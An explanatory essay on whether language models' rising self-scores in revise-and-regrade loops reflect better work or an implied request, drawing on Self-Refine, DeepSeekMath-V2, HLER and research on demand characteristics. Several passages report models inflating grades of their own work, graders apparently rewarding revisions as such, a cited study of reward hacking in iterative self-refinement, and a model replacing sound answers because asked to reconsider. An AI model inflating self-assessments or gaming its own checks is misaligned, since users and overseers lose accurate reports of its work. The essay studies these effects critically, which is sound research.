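# Do Rising Self-Scores Show That an AI Model Improved Its Work, or Only That It Was Asked To?

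## What happens when a model scores and revises its own work

A large language model produces text in reply to text, which can include its own earlier output. In self-refinement, one model drafts an answer, criticises the draft and rewrites it, with no outside feedback. If the model also gives each version a number, the procedure is a scored revision loop, and the numbers are self-scores. The model itself stays the same throughout, so any improvement has to be in the text. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) classes this kind of self-correction as "inference refinement", which improves a model's outputs without changing its parameters, the internal numbers set during training.

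When a model scores its work, revises it and scores it again, the second score is often higher. The revision may be better, or the model may have given a higher score because it had been asked for an improvement. Psychologists see a similar problem in experiments on people, whose answers can be shaped by demand characteristics, or cues about what result the researcher expects. An outside measure of quality, such as blind human ratings, software tests or a list of correct answers, would help distinguish the two explanations, but people often use self-scores because they have no such measure.

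### One draft, two scores

In an invented example, a librarian asks a model for a short notice telling members that the roof will be repaired from 3 to 14 March and that books can be returned through a box on Mill Street. The model drafts: "The library will close for a time because of building works. We apologise for any inconvenience."

The librarian then asks for a grade out of ten. The model receives the original request, the draft and the grading instruction, and replies with a 7. Next she asks what would make the notice better. The model answers that the notice lacks dates and instructions for returning books. She tells it to rewrite the notice with both, and the new version reads: "The library will close from 3 to 14 March for roof repairs. Please return books to the box on Mill Street." She asks for a grade again and gets a 9.

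Few people would dispute that 9. But the model might instead have written, "We are excited to share that the library will soon close briefly while we make it an even better place for you. Thank you for your patience and support!" This version is longer and warmer, but it still has no dates. A model could plausibly give it a 9 too. When a model grades the rewrite in an ordinary chat, the transcript already contains the old draft, the 7, the list of faults and the instruction to fix them, so anyone who read it could guess that the next score should be higher.

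### An ordinary way to use a model

In January 2025 the software developer Simon Willison discussed an experiment in which a programmer gave Claude, Anthropic's model, a Python puzzle. Claude had to search a list of a million random integers and find the difference between the smallest and the largest whose digits add up to 30. The programmer replied to each solution with only "write better code". According to Willison this worked, with reservations. Claude began to use numpy and numba, which speed up numerical Python, but the revisions sometimes introduced bugs and became wordier, in the style of corporate software.

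Willison was once surprised that telling a model to do better has any effect. He explains that the model keeps no memory between calls. Each new message includes a copy of the conversation so far, so "write better code" amounts to "here is some code, suggest ways to improve it", and it hardly matters who wrote the code. This is a sensible account of rewriting, but the experiment doesn't show whether authorship matters when the model grades work, because nobody asked Claude for a score.

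The experiment complicates the choice between "better work" and "only asked". A request to improve can change the text, and then the improvement is real even though the request caused it. The same request can also change how the model grades a text. In March 2026, an engineer at Anthropic described a loop for designing web pages in which the text of the prompt improved the work before any revision. With grading criteria in the prompt, even the first version was noticeably better than what the model produced without them, and the criteria's phrase about "museum quality" pushed the designs towards one particular look.

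Developers' guides routinely recommend some form of self-review. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* calls drafting, reviewing against criteria and refining "the most common chaining pattern", where chaining means splitting a task into several calls to the model. It also suggests asking Claude to verify its answer before it finishes, except for Claude Opus 5, which checks its work without being told and tends to overdo it when told. Google's *Prompt design strategies* offers a template for the Gemini 3 models with a "Validate" step, in which the model reviews its output against the user's task. Google's *Thinking prompting guide* advises asking Gemini to look for errors in its reasoning and check its final answer.

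Those instructions ask for a review but not a score. OpenAI's *GPT-5 for Coding* comes closer to a loop of scoring and revision. For new applications, it suggests telling the model to make up a private rubric, or list of grading criteria, with five to seven categories, and to start again if its answer does not get top marks in all of them. The prompt therefore tells the model what grade its work must reach before the model has produced any. Such advice dates quickly, though. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* warns against needless checking of small code changes, and its sample prompt tells the model to repeat tests only when new changes, failures or unresolved concerns justify it.

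### What the grader receives

Two loops with the same steps can give the grader quite different material. In an ordinary chat, the earlier versions and scores stay in view. In *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), the feedback prompt contained only the task, a few worked examples of good feedback and the latest version. The rewriting prompt contained every earlier version with its criticism, so that the model could avoid repeating its mistakes. A grader given only what was in that feedback prompt cannot compare the new text with the old one. It also doesn't have the old score, which removes one source of anchoring, the pull of an earlier number on a later judgment.

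Developers can also give the author and the grader separate conversations. Anthropic's *Define outcomes* documents a product feature in which an agent (a model that works through a task with tools) produces a file, and a grader checks it against a rubric in its own context window (the text a model can see). The stated purpose is to keep the author's choices from influencing the grader. Nowicki and Bhat (2026), in *Outcomes*, use the feature on research briefs, with a grader that keeps no memory between rounds, opens every web address and checks every quotation. Such a grader brings in facts from outside the model, so the loop is no longer pure self-refinement.

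Using a separate grader only partly solves the problem. The engineer at Anthropic found that agents confidently praise their own work even when a person would call it mediocre, and that a separate grader also starts out lenient, because language models tend to grade text from language models generously. But the separate grader was much easier to tune towards scepticism than the agent that did the work. Researchers can also compare a separate grader's scores with an outside measure. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024), one model edits essays and another gives them written comments and numerical scores, while human raters score the essays independently of this loop. Both models have the same rubric, and the prompts don't tell either one that the other is a model.

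Self-scores also depend on the rule for keeping revisions. Madaan and colleagues usually returned the last version, whatever its score. The exception was a task of inventing acronyms, where a rewrite could improve one quality and worsen another. For that task, the model scored several qualities separately, and the scores helped select the output. A stricter rule keeps a rewrite only if it scores higher than its predecessor. Under that rule the recorded score can never fall, even if the model grades at random, and the best score will tend to overstate the work's quality (selection inflation). Stopping rules can have a similar effect. The loop in Anthropic's documentation runs for up to three rounds by default and twenty at most, but it ends as soon as the grader finds the rubric satisfied, so one lucky pass is enough to stop it.

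### What a score is made of

A short equation helps to keep these influences apart. Let S_t be the score of version t. Then

S_t = a + bQ_t + D_t + e_t

Here Q_t is the version's true quality, which an outside measure is meant to estimate. The constant a is the grader's general leniency or severity, and b is the number of score points it gives for each extra point of quality. D_t is the demand effect plus everything else the context adds to or subtracts from the score, including the effects of the request to improve, the earlier score, and the label "revised". It also includes any bias the grader has toward length or polish, though unlike the other effects, this bias remains when the text is scored in a new conversation. The term e_t is noise, the part of the score that would change if the same prompt were run again.

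Subtracting the first score from the second gives

S_2 − S_1 = b(Q_2 − Q_1) + (D_2 − D_1) + (e_2 − e_1)

The constant a has dropped out. If a model overrates everything it writes by two points, both scores are higher but the difference between them is unchanged, so evidence that models overrate their own work does not by itself explain why the second score is higher. The same goes for any demand that is equally strong in both rounds. The feedback prompt of Madaan and colleagues asks for concrete improvements in every round, including the first, so its wording should affect both grades equally. Context can produce a rise only if it changes between the two grades, as it does in the librarian's chat.

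All this assumes one grader with a fixed a and b. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports, from 14,882 gradings, that replacing one judge model with another can move the scale's zero point and its resolution independently. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of models that grade essays, an upgrade within one model family moved scores by up to 13% of the scale. On a scale from 0 to 10 that is 1.3 points, which a developer who changed models between the two grades could mistake for progress.

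The invented figures below show six ways to get the librarian's two scores, 7 and then 9. In every row b is 1, and an arrow marks a change from the first grade to the second.

| What happened | a | Q | D | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rewrite is better | 1 | 6 → 8 | 0 | 0 |
| The context raised the grade | 1 | 6 | 0 → 2 | 0 |
| An unlucky grade, then a lucky one | 1 | 7 | 0 | −1 → 1 |
| A little of each | 1 | 6 → 6.8 | 0 → 0.7 | 0 → 0.5 |
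| The rewrite is worse | 1 | 6 → 5 | 0 → 3 | 0 |
| Someone changed the grader | 1 → 3 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

A reader can't tell from the 7 and the 9 alone which row applies. Running each grading prompt many times and averaging the scores would expose the third row, because noise averages out, but it would not reveal the second or the fifth. *LLM Judges as Raters* supports this for essay grading, where averaging repeated calls made a judge's scores more stable but no more accurate.

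To get at D, an experimenter can hold the text still and change what surrounds it, so that the term bQ cancels. The design of *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) does this for part of D. A judge model scores an answer from 0 to 5 under three conditions: with no history (C0), with a statement that the answer is a revision (C1), and with that statement plus an attempt number and an earlier score (C2). The total effect then splits into two parts:

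(C2 − C0) = (C1 − C0) + (C2 − C1)

The first part on the right is the effect of the word "revision". The second part is mostly of interest for the effect of the earlier score, but it can't isolate that effect because the attempt number is added at the same time. The split also doesn't measure the demand effect of the request itself, because labeling an answer as revised is quite different from having a user who has just asked for a better one.

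### Level, order and change

The question "Are the model's scores any good?" can mean several things, and it is easy to mistake an answer to one of them for an answer to another.

Scores can be accurate in two senses. Calibration means the level is right, so work that scores 7 deserves a 7. Discrimination means the order is right, so better work gets a higher number, whatever the numbers are. In practice, a grader can do well on one and badly on the other. *LLM Judges as Raters* describes two graders whose scores correlated equally well with human scores but differed by up to 219 points out of 1,000 on the same essays. That is about two points on a ten-point scale, as much as the librarian's rise from 7 to 9.

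A scored revision loop also depends on whether changes in score match changes in quality, which good calibration and good discrimination do not guarantee. A grader might score and rank fifty notices correctly when it grades each in a fresh conversation, yet add two points to anything it has just rewritten in the same chat. Its scores would then rise by two points even when the rewrite only moved a comma. Conversely, a grader that always scores two points too high would still measure every change correctly.

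Testing whether revision improves a piece of work requires comparing the scores of its successive versions with a judgment from outside the loop. The engineer at Anthropic did this informally, over five to fifteen rounds for each web design. The grader's scores generally rose and then levelled off. The engineer also tended to find later designs better, but regularly preferred one from the middle of the run to the last. One person's taste in web pages is weak evidence, but it bears on whether the work improved from version to version, which a high correlation across unrelated essays does not.

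## The case that rising scores reflect better work

The simplest explanation for a rising self-score is that the second version is better. There is good reason to believe this, because spotting a mistake is often easier than avoiding it. Someone who could not write a good notice can still see that one has no dates. Language models should also benefit from a second look because they write a draft one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and cannot go back to change it, but they can see the whole text when they grade it.

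On this view, the model finds a flaw in its work, fixes it, and gives a higher score because the flaw is gone. But the model may miss the flaw, break something else while fixing it, or raise the score even if the work is no better. Researchers have mostly studied the first two steps, so there is much better evidence that revision can improve the work than that self-scores follow the improvement.

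### Finding a flaw and avoiding it

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, gave the intuition a precise form, the generation-verification gap. Suppose a model answers the same question many times, judges each answer and discards the ones it judges badly. The gap is the average quality of the answers that remain minus the average quality of them all. For a generator f and a verifier g,

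gap(f, g) = J(f[w_g]) − J(f)

Here J is average true quality, w_g is the weight the verifier assigns to an answer (in the simplest case, 1 to keep it and 0 to discard it), and f[w_g] is the generator's output after that weighting. When a model judges its own answers, f and g are the same. If 4 of its 10 answers are right and it keeps 5, of which 3 are right, accuracy rises from 40% to 60%, a gap of 20 points.

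For a single question, with u for the true quality of an answer, the definition reduces to

gap = Cov(w, u) / E(w)

so the gap is positive exactly when better answers tend to get more weight. Leniency does no harm in itself. A model that adds two points to every grade and keeps the top half of its answers has the same gap as a strict one, while a model that gives everything a 10 has no gap at all. The gap therefore measures discrimination and not calibration.

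In the experiments, models from several families answered each question 128 times and judged each answer once. On school mathematics, the smallest models had a gap of zero or less. In larger models, the gap, measured as a share of the room left for improvement, grew with the amount of computation used in training, provided that the model reasoned before giving a score. On factual trivia, the gap stayed below one point even for a Qwen-2 model with 72 billion parameters that got 41% of the questions right. This makes sense, since a model that doesn't know a fact has no easier way to check it.

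The Sudoku results were more surprising because checking a completed four-by-four grid is trivial for a person, yet the smaller Qwen-2 models gained nothing from filtering their own answers. The 72-billion-parameter model did raise its accuracy this way, from about 9% to 26%. The nature of the task alone therefore can't show whether checking is easier than solving for a particular model.

Song and colleagues also found that when models graded their own answers from 1 to 10, every model gave 10 most often. Raising the minimum grade for keeping an answer still generally left a more accurate set, so the grades carried some information even though they were far too generous.

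The gap gives only limited support for a revision loop, because sorting finished answers is a different task from repairing one. When Song and colleagues retrained models on their own filtered answers and repeated the process, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds. Rewriting may behave differently from retraining, but the gap is little evidence that a self-score still rising in the eighth round reflects better work. Some of the accuracy gained by retraining also came from models learning to put their answers in the format that the marking program required, which had nothing to do with judgment.

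### Self-Refine and the weak first prompt

Madaan and colleagues directly tested whether models can repair their own work, and much of the later research on self-refinement starts from their results. GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4 each revised their own output up to four times on seven tasks: writing dialogue replies, speeding up code, making code more readable, reversing the sentiment of reviews, inventing acronyms, solving school mathematics problems and writing text that included 20 to 30 specified concepts. Automatic metrics scored the mathematics, code speed and concept coverage. For most of the other tasks, people compared a sample of outputs without knowing which was which, and GPT-4 served as an additional judge.

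The average gain was about 20 points. GPT-4 sped up 36.0% of programs after revision, up from 27.3% before, and its revised dialogue replies won 74.6% of comparisons. In mathematics, however, no model gained more than 0.2 points. In 94% of cases, ChatGPT's feedback on the mathematics was that everything looked good. The gain exceeded five points when an outside source told the model that an answer was wrong, so the models could repair some errors that they could not find themselves.

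One comparison shows how much of a model's improvement came from the chance to revise alone. ChatGPT sped up 23.9% of programs at its first attempt. When it could revise its code, that share rose to 24.8% with no feedback, 26.0% with a generic comment such as "Improve the efficiency of the code", and 27.5% with specific criticism. So the chance to revise produced about a quarter of the full gain, and the content of the feedback mattered for the rest. The differences are small, but they come from measurements of the programs, not from the model's opinion of them.

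People preferred the refined output even when they compared it with four separate first drafts from ChatGPT. This is evidence against the possibility that the model only got lucky by having several chances to write a good version.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found a less favorable explanation for one of the largest gains. In the task with 20 to 30 concepts, the first prompt had not clearly said that the text must include all of them, but the criticism step pointed out which ones were missing. With the original prompts, self-correction raised coverage from 53.0% to 61.1%. When Huang and colleagues added an instruction to the first prompt to include all the concepts, the first draft covered 81.8%, and self-correction reduced this to 75.1%.

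The original improvement was still real despite this objection. The revised texts contained more of the required concepts, so a self-score that rose with them would have been correct. But revision mostly made up for an unclear request, and a clear request achieved more in a single step. When someone tells a model half of what they want and adds the other half when asking for changes, the revision should bring large, real gains.

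Huang and colleagues found that revision usually lowered accuracy on reasoning questions. GPT-4's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 95.5% to 89.0% after two rounds of revision. GPT-3.5's fell from 75.8% to 41.8% on a test of common sense, where the wrong options often look relevant. When revision stopped as soon as an answer matched the answer key, GPT-3.5's mathematics score instead rose from 75.9% to 84.3%, because the model could no longer change correct answers to wrong ones.

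The wording of the request may also have mattered. GPT-4-Turbo got 91.5% of 200 mathematics questions right at first. Its score fell to 88.0% after an instruction to "report any serious problems you find", but only to 91.0% after an instruction to verify whether its answer was correct. The gap between the two instructions is six questions, so it may be chance. But it fits the idea that asking a model for faults can make it find some in a sound answer and change the work for the worse.

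### Wrong answers made right, right answers made wrong

Those models are now old, and more recent ones do better on suitable tasks. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, gave five models a chance to revise their answers without outside feedback. Their clearest case was Boolean satisfiability (SAT), in which the model is given a formula made up of many clauses and must set each variable to true or false so that every clause holds. Finding such an assignment can be very hard, but checking one only requires going through the clauses.

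The table shows the share of all questions on which revision corrected a wrong answer, then the share on which it made a right answer wrong. BBEH (BIG-Bench Extra Hard) is a set of difficult reasoning tasks. HLE (Humanity's Last Exam) is a set of expert-level questions, and the table covers only the multiple-choice ones without images.

| Model | SAT | BBEH, open answers | BBEH, multiple choice | HLE |
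|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 32.5 / 2.1 | 12.7 / 4.1 | 8.5 / 9.75 | 9.0 / 6.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17.9 / 0.0 | 9.9 / 6.8 | 12.75 / 13.25 | 11.0 / 8.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 14.5 / 0.4 | 14.1 / 2.4 | 7.0 / 3.25 | 15.0 / 8.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 22.6 / 0.4 | 14.8 / 9.6 | 15.5 / 9.75 | 15.5 / 8.5 |
| Gemini Pro | 3.0 / 0.0 | 1.8 / 0.4 | 4.0 / 2.9 | 10.6 / 9.3 |

On the 234 SAT formulas, Mistral Large corrected 76 wrong answers and made 5 right ones wrong. Together, the five models corrected 212 answers and made 7 wrong, which is hard to explain unless they could tell a valid assignment from an invalid one. They received no new facts about the formulas. But the second prompt, unlike the first, told them to check the clauses one by one, so a version of the objection from Huang and colleagues still applies. A first prompt with the same checking procedure might have done as well.

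The gains on HLE are much weaker evidence. DeepSeek V3.1 began with 13.5% of its answers right and ended with 20.0%, but it abandoned well over half of the answers that had been right. When most answers are wrong, random changes can raise accuracy even if the model recognises none of its mistakes. If every question had five options and the model always switched to another one at random, it would correct about 22% of all answers and spoil 13.5%, a larger net gain than DeepSeek's.

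Stav and colleagues also had two language models rate how easy it is to verify an answer in each of the 23 BBEH tasks. Those ratings correlated at 0.65 with the average gain from revision. "Zebra" logic puzzles gained 16.2 points, while film recommendations lost 4.3. When asked to reconsider its clues in the word game Codenames, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced 98.7% of them, and its average score fell from 0.990 to 0.889. The model seems to have changed its clues because the request implied that it should, whether or not they needed changing.

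Small models remain poor at improving their own answers. In *More Yap Less Meaning*, Igitkhanian and Arakelyan (2026) tested models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on arithmetic and logic. When a model got a question wrong, they showed it the correct answer and its own faulty reasoning, and had it write a hint that didn't reveal the answer. The model then tried again with the hint. Accuracy rose by only 4.4% on average, and longer hints tended to go with smaller gains.

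Igitkhanian and Arakelyan argue that a model that can't find its error when it has the answer is unlikely to find it without the answer. That is reasonable, but in their test, unlike in an ordinary revision, the model had to put its diagnosis into a hint, and at the second attempt it saw the question and the hint but not its earlier reasoning. A model might notice a mistake in a calculation and still write a useless hint about it.

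Most of these studies of revised answers did not ask the models for self-scores. Madaan and colleagues did in their acronym task, to help select the output, but they measured the gain by comparing outputs. The studies show that a second version can be better, most reliably when the model can check the answer against explicit conditions. They don't show whether the model's self-score would have risen only when the answer improved.

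### Training a model to grade its own proofs

Developers can train a model to score its own work accurately. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek did this for mathematical proofs. Before this training, DeepSeek's proof-writing model tended to call its own proofs correct even when a separate verifier easily found flaws in them.

They built the verifier first. They collected 17,503 contest problems, generated proofs with an earlier model and had mathematicians score a sample. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a sound proof with minor errors or omissions got 0.5, and a fatally flawed one got 0. The verifier then learned by reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many outputs and training makes the well-rewarded ones more likely. If the experts' score was s and the verifier's was s′, the reward was

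1 − |s′ − s|

A verifier that approved everything would receive no reward for the fatally flawed proofs. In terms of the earlier score equation, this reward penalises both general leniency (a) and insensitivity to quality (b).

The verifier could still earn the full reward by giving the right score and citing flaws that didn't exist. To prevent this, Shao and colleagues trained a "meta-verifier" to judge whether the reported flaws existed and justified the score, and they multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. The meta-verifier's average rating of the analyses' quality rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores were no less accurate.

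Next they trained the proof-writing model, the generator, to produce a proof followed by an analysis and a score of its own. Its reward was

R = R_format × (0.76 s + 0.24 R_Z), where R_Z = (1 − |s′ − s|) × R_meta

Now s is the verifier's score for the proof and s′ is the generator's self-score. R_format checks that the output has the required layout, and R_meta measures the quality of the written self-analysis. The table shows the reward for several outcomes, assuming the layout is correct and the analysis gets full marks.

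| Verifier's score | Self-score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

For any given proof, the generator gets the highest reward by scoring it honestly. But an honest report of failure earns only about a quarter of the reward for a correct proof, so the generator does best by finding and fixing its errors before it finishes. The prompt also tells the model to award itself a 1 only if it can't find any problem, and says that presenting unresolved issues is "totally ok". A model that follows these instructions has no reason to think the user wants a high score.

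Training alternated between the verifier and the generator because better proofs have subtler errors. In the last two rounds, repeated checks by the verifier and meta-verifier replaced all human labels.

Shao and colleagues then tested revision on 31 problems from the 2024 shortlist for the International Mathematical Olympiad. The generator made 32 separate attempts at each problem and could revise each proof up to seven times, stopping early if it gave itself a perfect score. The final verifier rated proofs substantially higher when the generator had more rounds of revision, and it rated the proofs with the best self-scores well above average. However, these ratings were not fully independent, since the generator had been developed from the verifier and trained to predict a verifier's scores.

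Human experts graded the system's contest proofs. It solved five of six problems from the 2025 Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. The system started with 64 proofs per problem, checked each one 64 times, and revised the best candidates for up to 16 rounds. The proofs of fully solved problems passed all 64 checks, and the generator usually identified real faults in the other proofs. This is good evidence that the trained scores reflected quality, although the experts saw only the finished proofs and could not judge whether each earlier rise in score was deserved.

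*ARIES* (Zeng, Cui and colleagues, 2025) compares trained and untrained versions of Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, given the same request to revise. In addition to the usual training on which of two answers is preferable, the ARIES versions had learned to produce a better answer when shown a question and a poor answer to it. Each version answered directly and then revised its answer three times.

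On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model compares answers with those of a reference model, the best version without refinement training won 33.5% of comparisons with its first answers and 27.8% after revision. The best ARIES version rose from 46.8% to 63.3%. After a correction for length, since longer answers tend to do well on such benchmarks, the version without refinement training barely changed, from 34.1% to 34.5%, while the ARIES version still rose from 45.0% to 62.3%. In mathematics, the same ARIES version gained less than two points. Asking a model to improve its answers can evidently make them better, worse or neither, depending on how the model has learned to respond.

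### Can uneven gains rule out a demand effect?

A user with no outside measure might still look for clues in the pattern of the self-scores. If the model were only responding to the request, one might expect every criterion to go up together. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *HLER*, provide data of this kind from a system that writes economics papers. Several agents check a dataset, propose questions, run the statistics and write the paper. A reviewer agent scores each draft from 1 to 10 and can ask for more analysis or clearer writing. These are its average scores over 12 completed runs:

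| Criterion | First draft | Second draft | Final draft | Total rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.2 | 5.3 | 5.5 | 0.3 |
| Identification | 4.1 | 5.2 | 5.5 | 1.4 |
| Data quality | 5.4 | 5.8 | 6.1 | 0.7 |
| Clarity | 4.3 | 5.8 | 6.4 | 2.1 |
| Policy relevance | 5.1 | 5.5 | 5.8 | 0.7 |
| Overall | 4.8 | 5.9 | 6.3 | 1.5 |

Zhu and Wang point out that revision should improve the writing and the robustness of the results more than the underlying idea. The scores fit this pattern, with clarity rising by 2.1 points and novelty by only 0.3. If the request adds the same number of points to every criterion and the papers did not become less novel, then, leaving noise aside, the request adds at most 0.3 points. At least 1.8 of the 2.1 points for clarity must therefore come from something else.

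The weak point is the assumption that a demand effect would raise every score equally. A grader may well expect revision to improve a paper's prose more than its originality, and score accordingly. In the first round, the reviewer also asked the writer for more robustness checks in 10 of the 12 runs and for a clearer discussion of identification in 8. The scores for clarity and identification should therefore rise most whether the revisions were good or the reviewer simply rewarded the paper for appearing to follow its advice.

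Some of the improvement was probably real, since the system ran new statistical analyses between drafts. One paper, on rural women's work in China, raised its identification score from 3.2 to 5.8 over three rounds of revision. It also grew about 30% longer, which would have raised the score too if the grader was biased toward longer papers.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 both wrote and reviewed the drafts, with different prompts for the two roles. People chose the research questions and decided whether to approve the finished papers, but no person rated the drafts. HLER therefore has no human scores like those in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*. Zhu and Wang acknowledge the circularity and call for independent reviewers.

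Their figures also give another reason for doubt. The first draft's overall score, 4.8, equals the average of its scores on the five criteria. The second draft's overall score, 5.9, is higher than its score on any single criterion, so no weighted average of the five could produce it. The reviewer may have given credit for some merit that the criteria left out, or it may have raised the score because the paper had been revised.

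## The case that rising scores answer an implied request

If the reviewer in HLER raised its overall score because it was reading a revision, it behaved the way psychologists suspect people do in experiments. Their theory, now more than sixty years old, is that a procedure can bring about the result it seems designed to produce, even when nobody lies or asks for that result.

### The good subject

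Orne (1962), in *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment*, describes looking for a task so pointless that people would refuse to do it. Orne, who studied hypnosis at Harvard Medical School, needed such a task to test whether hypnotised people are unusually obedient. In one attempt, each participant was given about 2,000 sheets of random digits, with 224 additions to do per sheet. The experimenter took the participant's watch and promised to return eventually, but gave up after five and a half hours, before the participant did. In a harsher version, a card told participants to tear each finished sheet into at least 32 pieces and start the next. They still worked for hours, and later said they had thought the task was a test of endurance or something like it.

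These groups had only three or four people each, and their behaviour shows obedience, not biased answers. Orne also claimed that volunteers want the study to succeed. A "good subject" tries to work out what the experiment is for and, as far as possible, behaves in a way that supports the hypothesis. Orne called the cues that reveal the hypothesis "demand characteristics". They include campus rumours, the wording of the recruitment notice, the experimenter's manner and the procedure itself. If researchers give a test twice with some treatment in between, he wrote, "even the dullest college student is aware that some change is expected". A scored revision loop has the same structure, with grading as the test and rewriting as the treatment.

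Orne's laboratory then tried to produce an effect from the cues alone. Other researchers had reported that people deprived of sights and sounds do worse on various tests, and Orne suspected that the alarming preparations were partly responsible. All his participants spent four hours in a well-lit room with comfortable chairs, ice water and a sandwich, so they weren't deprived of anything. One group signed release forms and had a red panic button. The experimenter told ten other people that they were only a control group and gave them no button. Everyone took the same tests before and after. The groups differed in the direction Orne had predicted on 13 of 14 measures, although only six of the differences passed a lenient 10% significance threshold. Together, the measures gave a one-tailed probability of 0.001. The sample was small, but the room can't explain the difference because it was the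 same for both groups.

Two of Orne's caveats matter for models. He thought people respond to demand largely unconsciously. In one of his hypnosis studies, whether participants had grasped the hypothesis was a better predictor of their behaviour than their own account of what they had done. By analogy, asking a model whether the request influenced its grade may not reveal much. Orne also suspected that cues work best when they are clear but not blatant. People who are fully aware of what the experimenter hopes for may try so hard to be honest that they bias their answers the other way.

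### Wanting to look good

Milton Rosenberg proposed a different motive, evaluation apprehension, which is a participant's worry about how the experimenter will judge them. His paper *When Dissonance Fails* (1965) revisited experiments in which people write essays against their own opinions for money. Earlier researchers had found that small payments changed people's opinions more than large ones. Rosenberg suspected that well-paid participants hid any change because they didn't want to look as if they could be bought. So he had one researcher collect and pay for the essays and another, apparently working on an unrelated study, ask about opinions. With the two tasks separated, larger payments went with larger changes in opinion. Developers take much the same precaution when they give the grader a separate conversation.

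Weber and Cook (1972) distinguished four roles that participants may adopt. The good subject tries to confirm the hypothesis, and the apprehensive subject tries to make a good impression. The faithful subject follows the instructions and ignores any suspicions about the purpose, while the negativistic subject tries to spoil the result.

The roles have different effects in a scored revision loop. An apprehensive grader, which tries to make its work look good, may inflate both scores, and this need not change the difference between them. A faithful grader inflates neither. A good subject may keep the first score modest and raise the second, which is the pattern that needs explaining. But apprehension could also raise the second score more than the first, because a model that listed the faults in its draft, rewrote it and then gave the new version the same score would look incompetent.

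### How strongly do people respond?

*A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics*, by Coles and colleagues, combines 252 effects from 52 studies in which researchers varied what they told participants about the hypothesis. On average, these cues moved answers towards the hypothesis by 0.21 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.12 to 0.31. If grades for library notices had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, that would be about a third of a point, far less than the librarian's rise from 7 to 9.

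The effects vary widely around this average, however. The prediction interval for a new effect runs from −0.46 to 0.89. If the underlying effects follow a normal curve with the spread that Coles and colleagues estimated, about a quarter of them go against the hypothesis. Demand can therefore hide a real difference as well as create a false one. Its effect could still be large in a particular setting, but given the small average, nobody should assume that it is.

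Political scientists have found even less. Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, repeated five well-known survey experiments with more than 12,000 people. In one, respondents chose between news items from sources such as Fox News and MSNBC. Some people learned nothing about the purpose, while others learned that the researchers expected them to prefer outlets friendly to their party. In a further version, some learned that the researchers expected the opposite. If T is the average answer in the treatment group and C the average in the control group, the quantity of interest is

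(T_told − C_told) − (T_untold − C_untold)

This is the change in the experiment's result that comes from revealing its purpose, and on average it was indistinguishable from zero.

To find out whether people couldn't help the researchers or didn't care to, Mummolo and Peterson offered some respondents a 25-cent bonus for answers that supported the hypothesis. One experiment tested whether people were less willing to attack a country developing nuclear weapons if it was a democracy. Among workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, the bonus increased the effect by 14 percentage points. In an experiment on welfare, it added about five points, a borderline result. In samples from the survey company Qualtrics, whose respondents seemed less attentive, the bonus changed nothing.

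*No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* (2025) reports a similar outcome. Its 2,254 participants divided money, judged a moral dilemma or took part in an exercise meant to change their attitudes toward a group. Telling them the hypothesis changed what they thought the study was about, but not how they behaved.

These null results are a serious problem for anyone who assumes a demand effect, but they don't apply directly to models. Many of the survey respondents could not pick the hypothesis from a list minutes after reading it, whereas a model receives the whole conversation again each time it answers. Most of the experiments also showed each person only one condition, so someone who wanted to help had to guess what the others were seeing. In an ordinary revision chat, the grader has the old draft and its score. Mummolo and Peterson's bonus suggests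 that attentive people can produce a demand effect when they have a reason to, but it doesn't show whether training gives a model a similar reason.

### The study-skills course

The closest human parallel to a rising self-score comes from research on memory. *Getting What You Want by Revising What You Had* (Conway and Ross, 1984) describes a study in which students rated their study skills and were randomly assigned to a study-skills course or a waiting list. After the course, both groups rated their skills again and tried to recall their original ratings. Students who had taken the course remembered their original ratings as lower than they had been, while those on the waiting list showed no systematic bias.

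The students on the course reported more improvement than those on the waiting list and expected better examination results, but their grades were no better. They later remembered their grades for that term as higher than they were. Conway and Ross argued that people reconstruct the past using their theories about what causes change, such as the belief that courses improve skills.

The parallel is imperfect because the students made room for improvement by taking a lower view of their past, whereas in a revision chat the first score is already in the transcript. A model can report progress from a 7 only by raising the second score. A user could get closer to the original experiment by asking the model, after the rewrite, to grade the first draft again.

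Other studies have looked for the same pattern without a course. *From chump to champ* (2001) found that people are more critical of their distant past selves than of their present selves, even when ratings made at the time show no improvement. It suggests that people criticize their past selves to make their present selves look better. But *A Cognitive–Ecological Approach to Temporal Self-Appraisals* (2024) found no evidence of such a motive in six experiments with 1,796 participants. It proposes instead that people reinforce their good attributes over time, so the attributes that distinguish their past selves tend to be bad. If that is right, people can exaggerate their progress without wanting to flatter themselves, and it is less strange to explain a model's rising self-scores without assuming that the model wants anything.

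Expectations of change also affect self-ratings in studies where researchers don't want them to. *Communication skills training and the conceptual structure of empathy among medical students* describes 295 medical students in Japan who, after a training course, rated both their current empathy and their empathy before the course. The paper acknowledges that students may assume they must have learned something. But asking them before the course has its own drawback, known as response-shift bias. People who know little about a skill can't judge how much of it they lack, and training can make them rate themselves lower by raising their standards.

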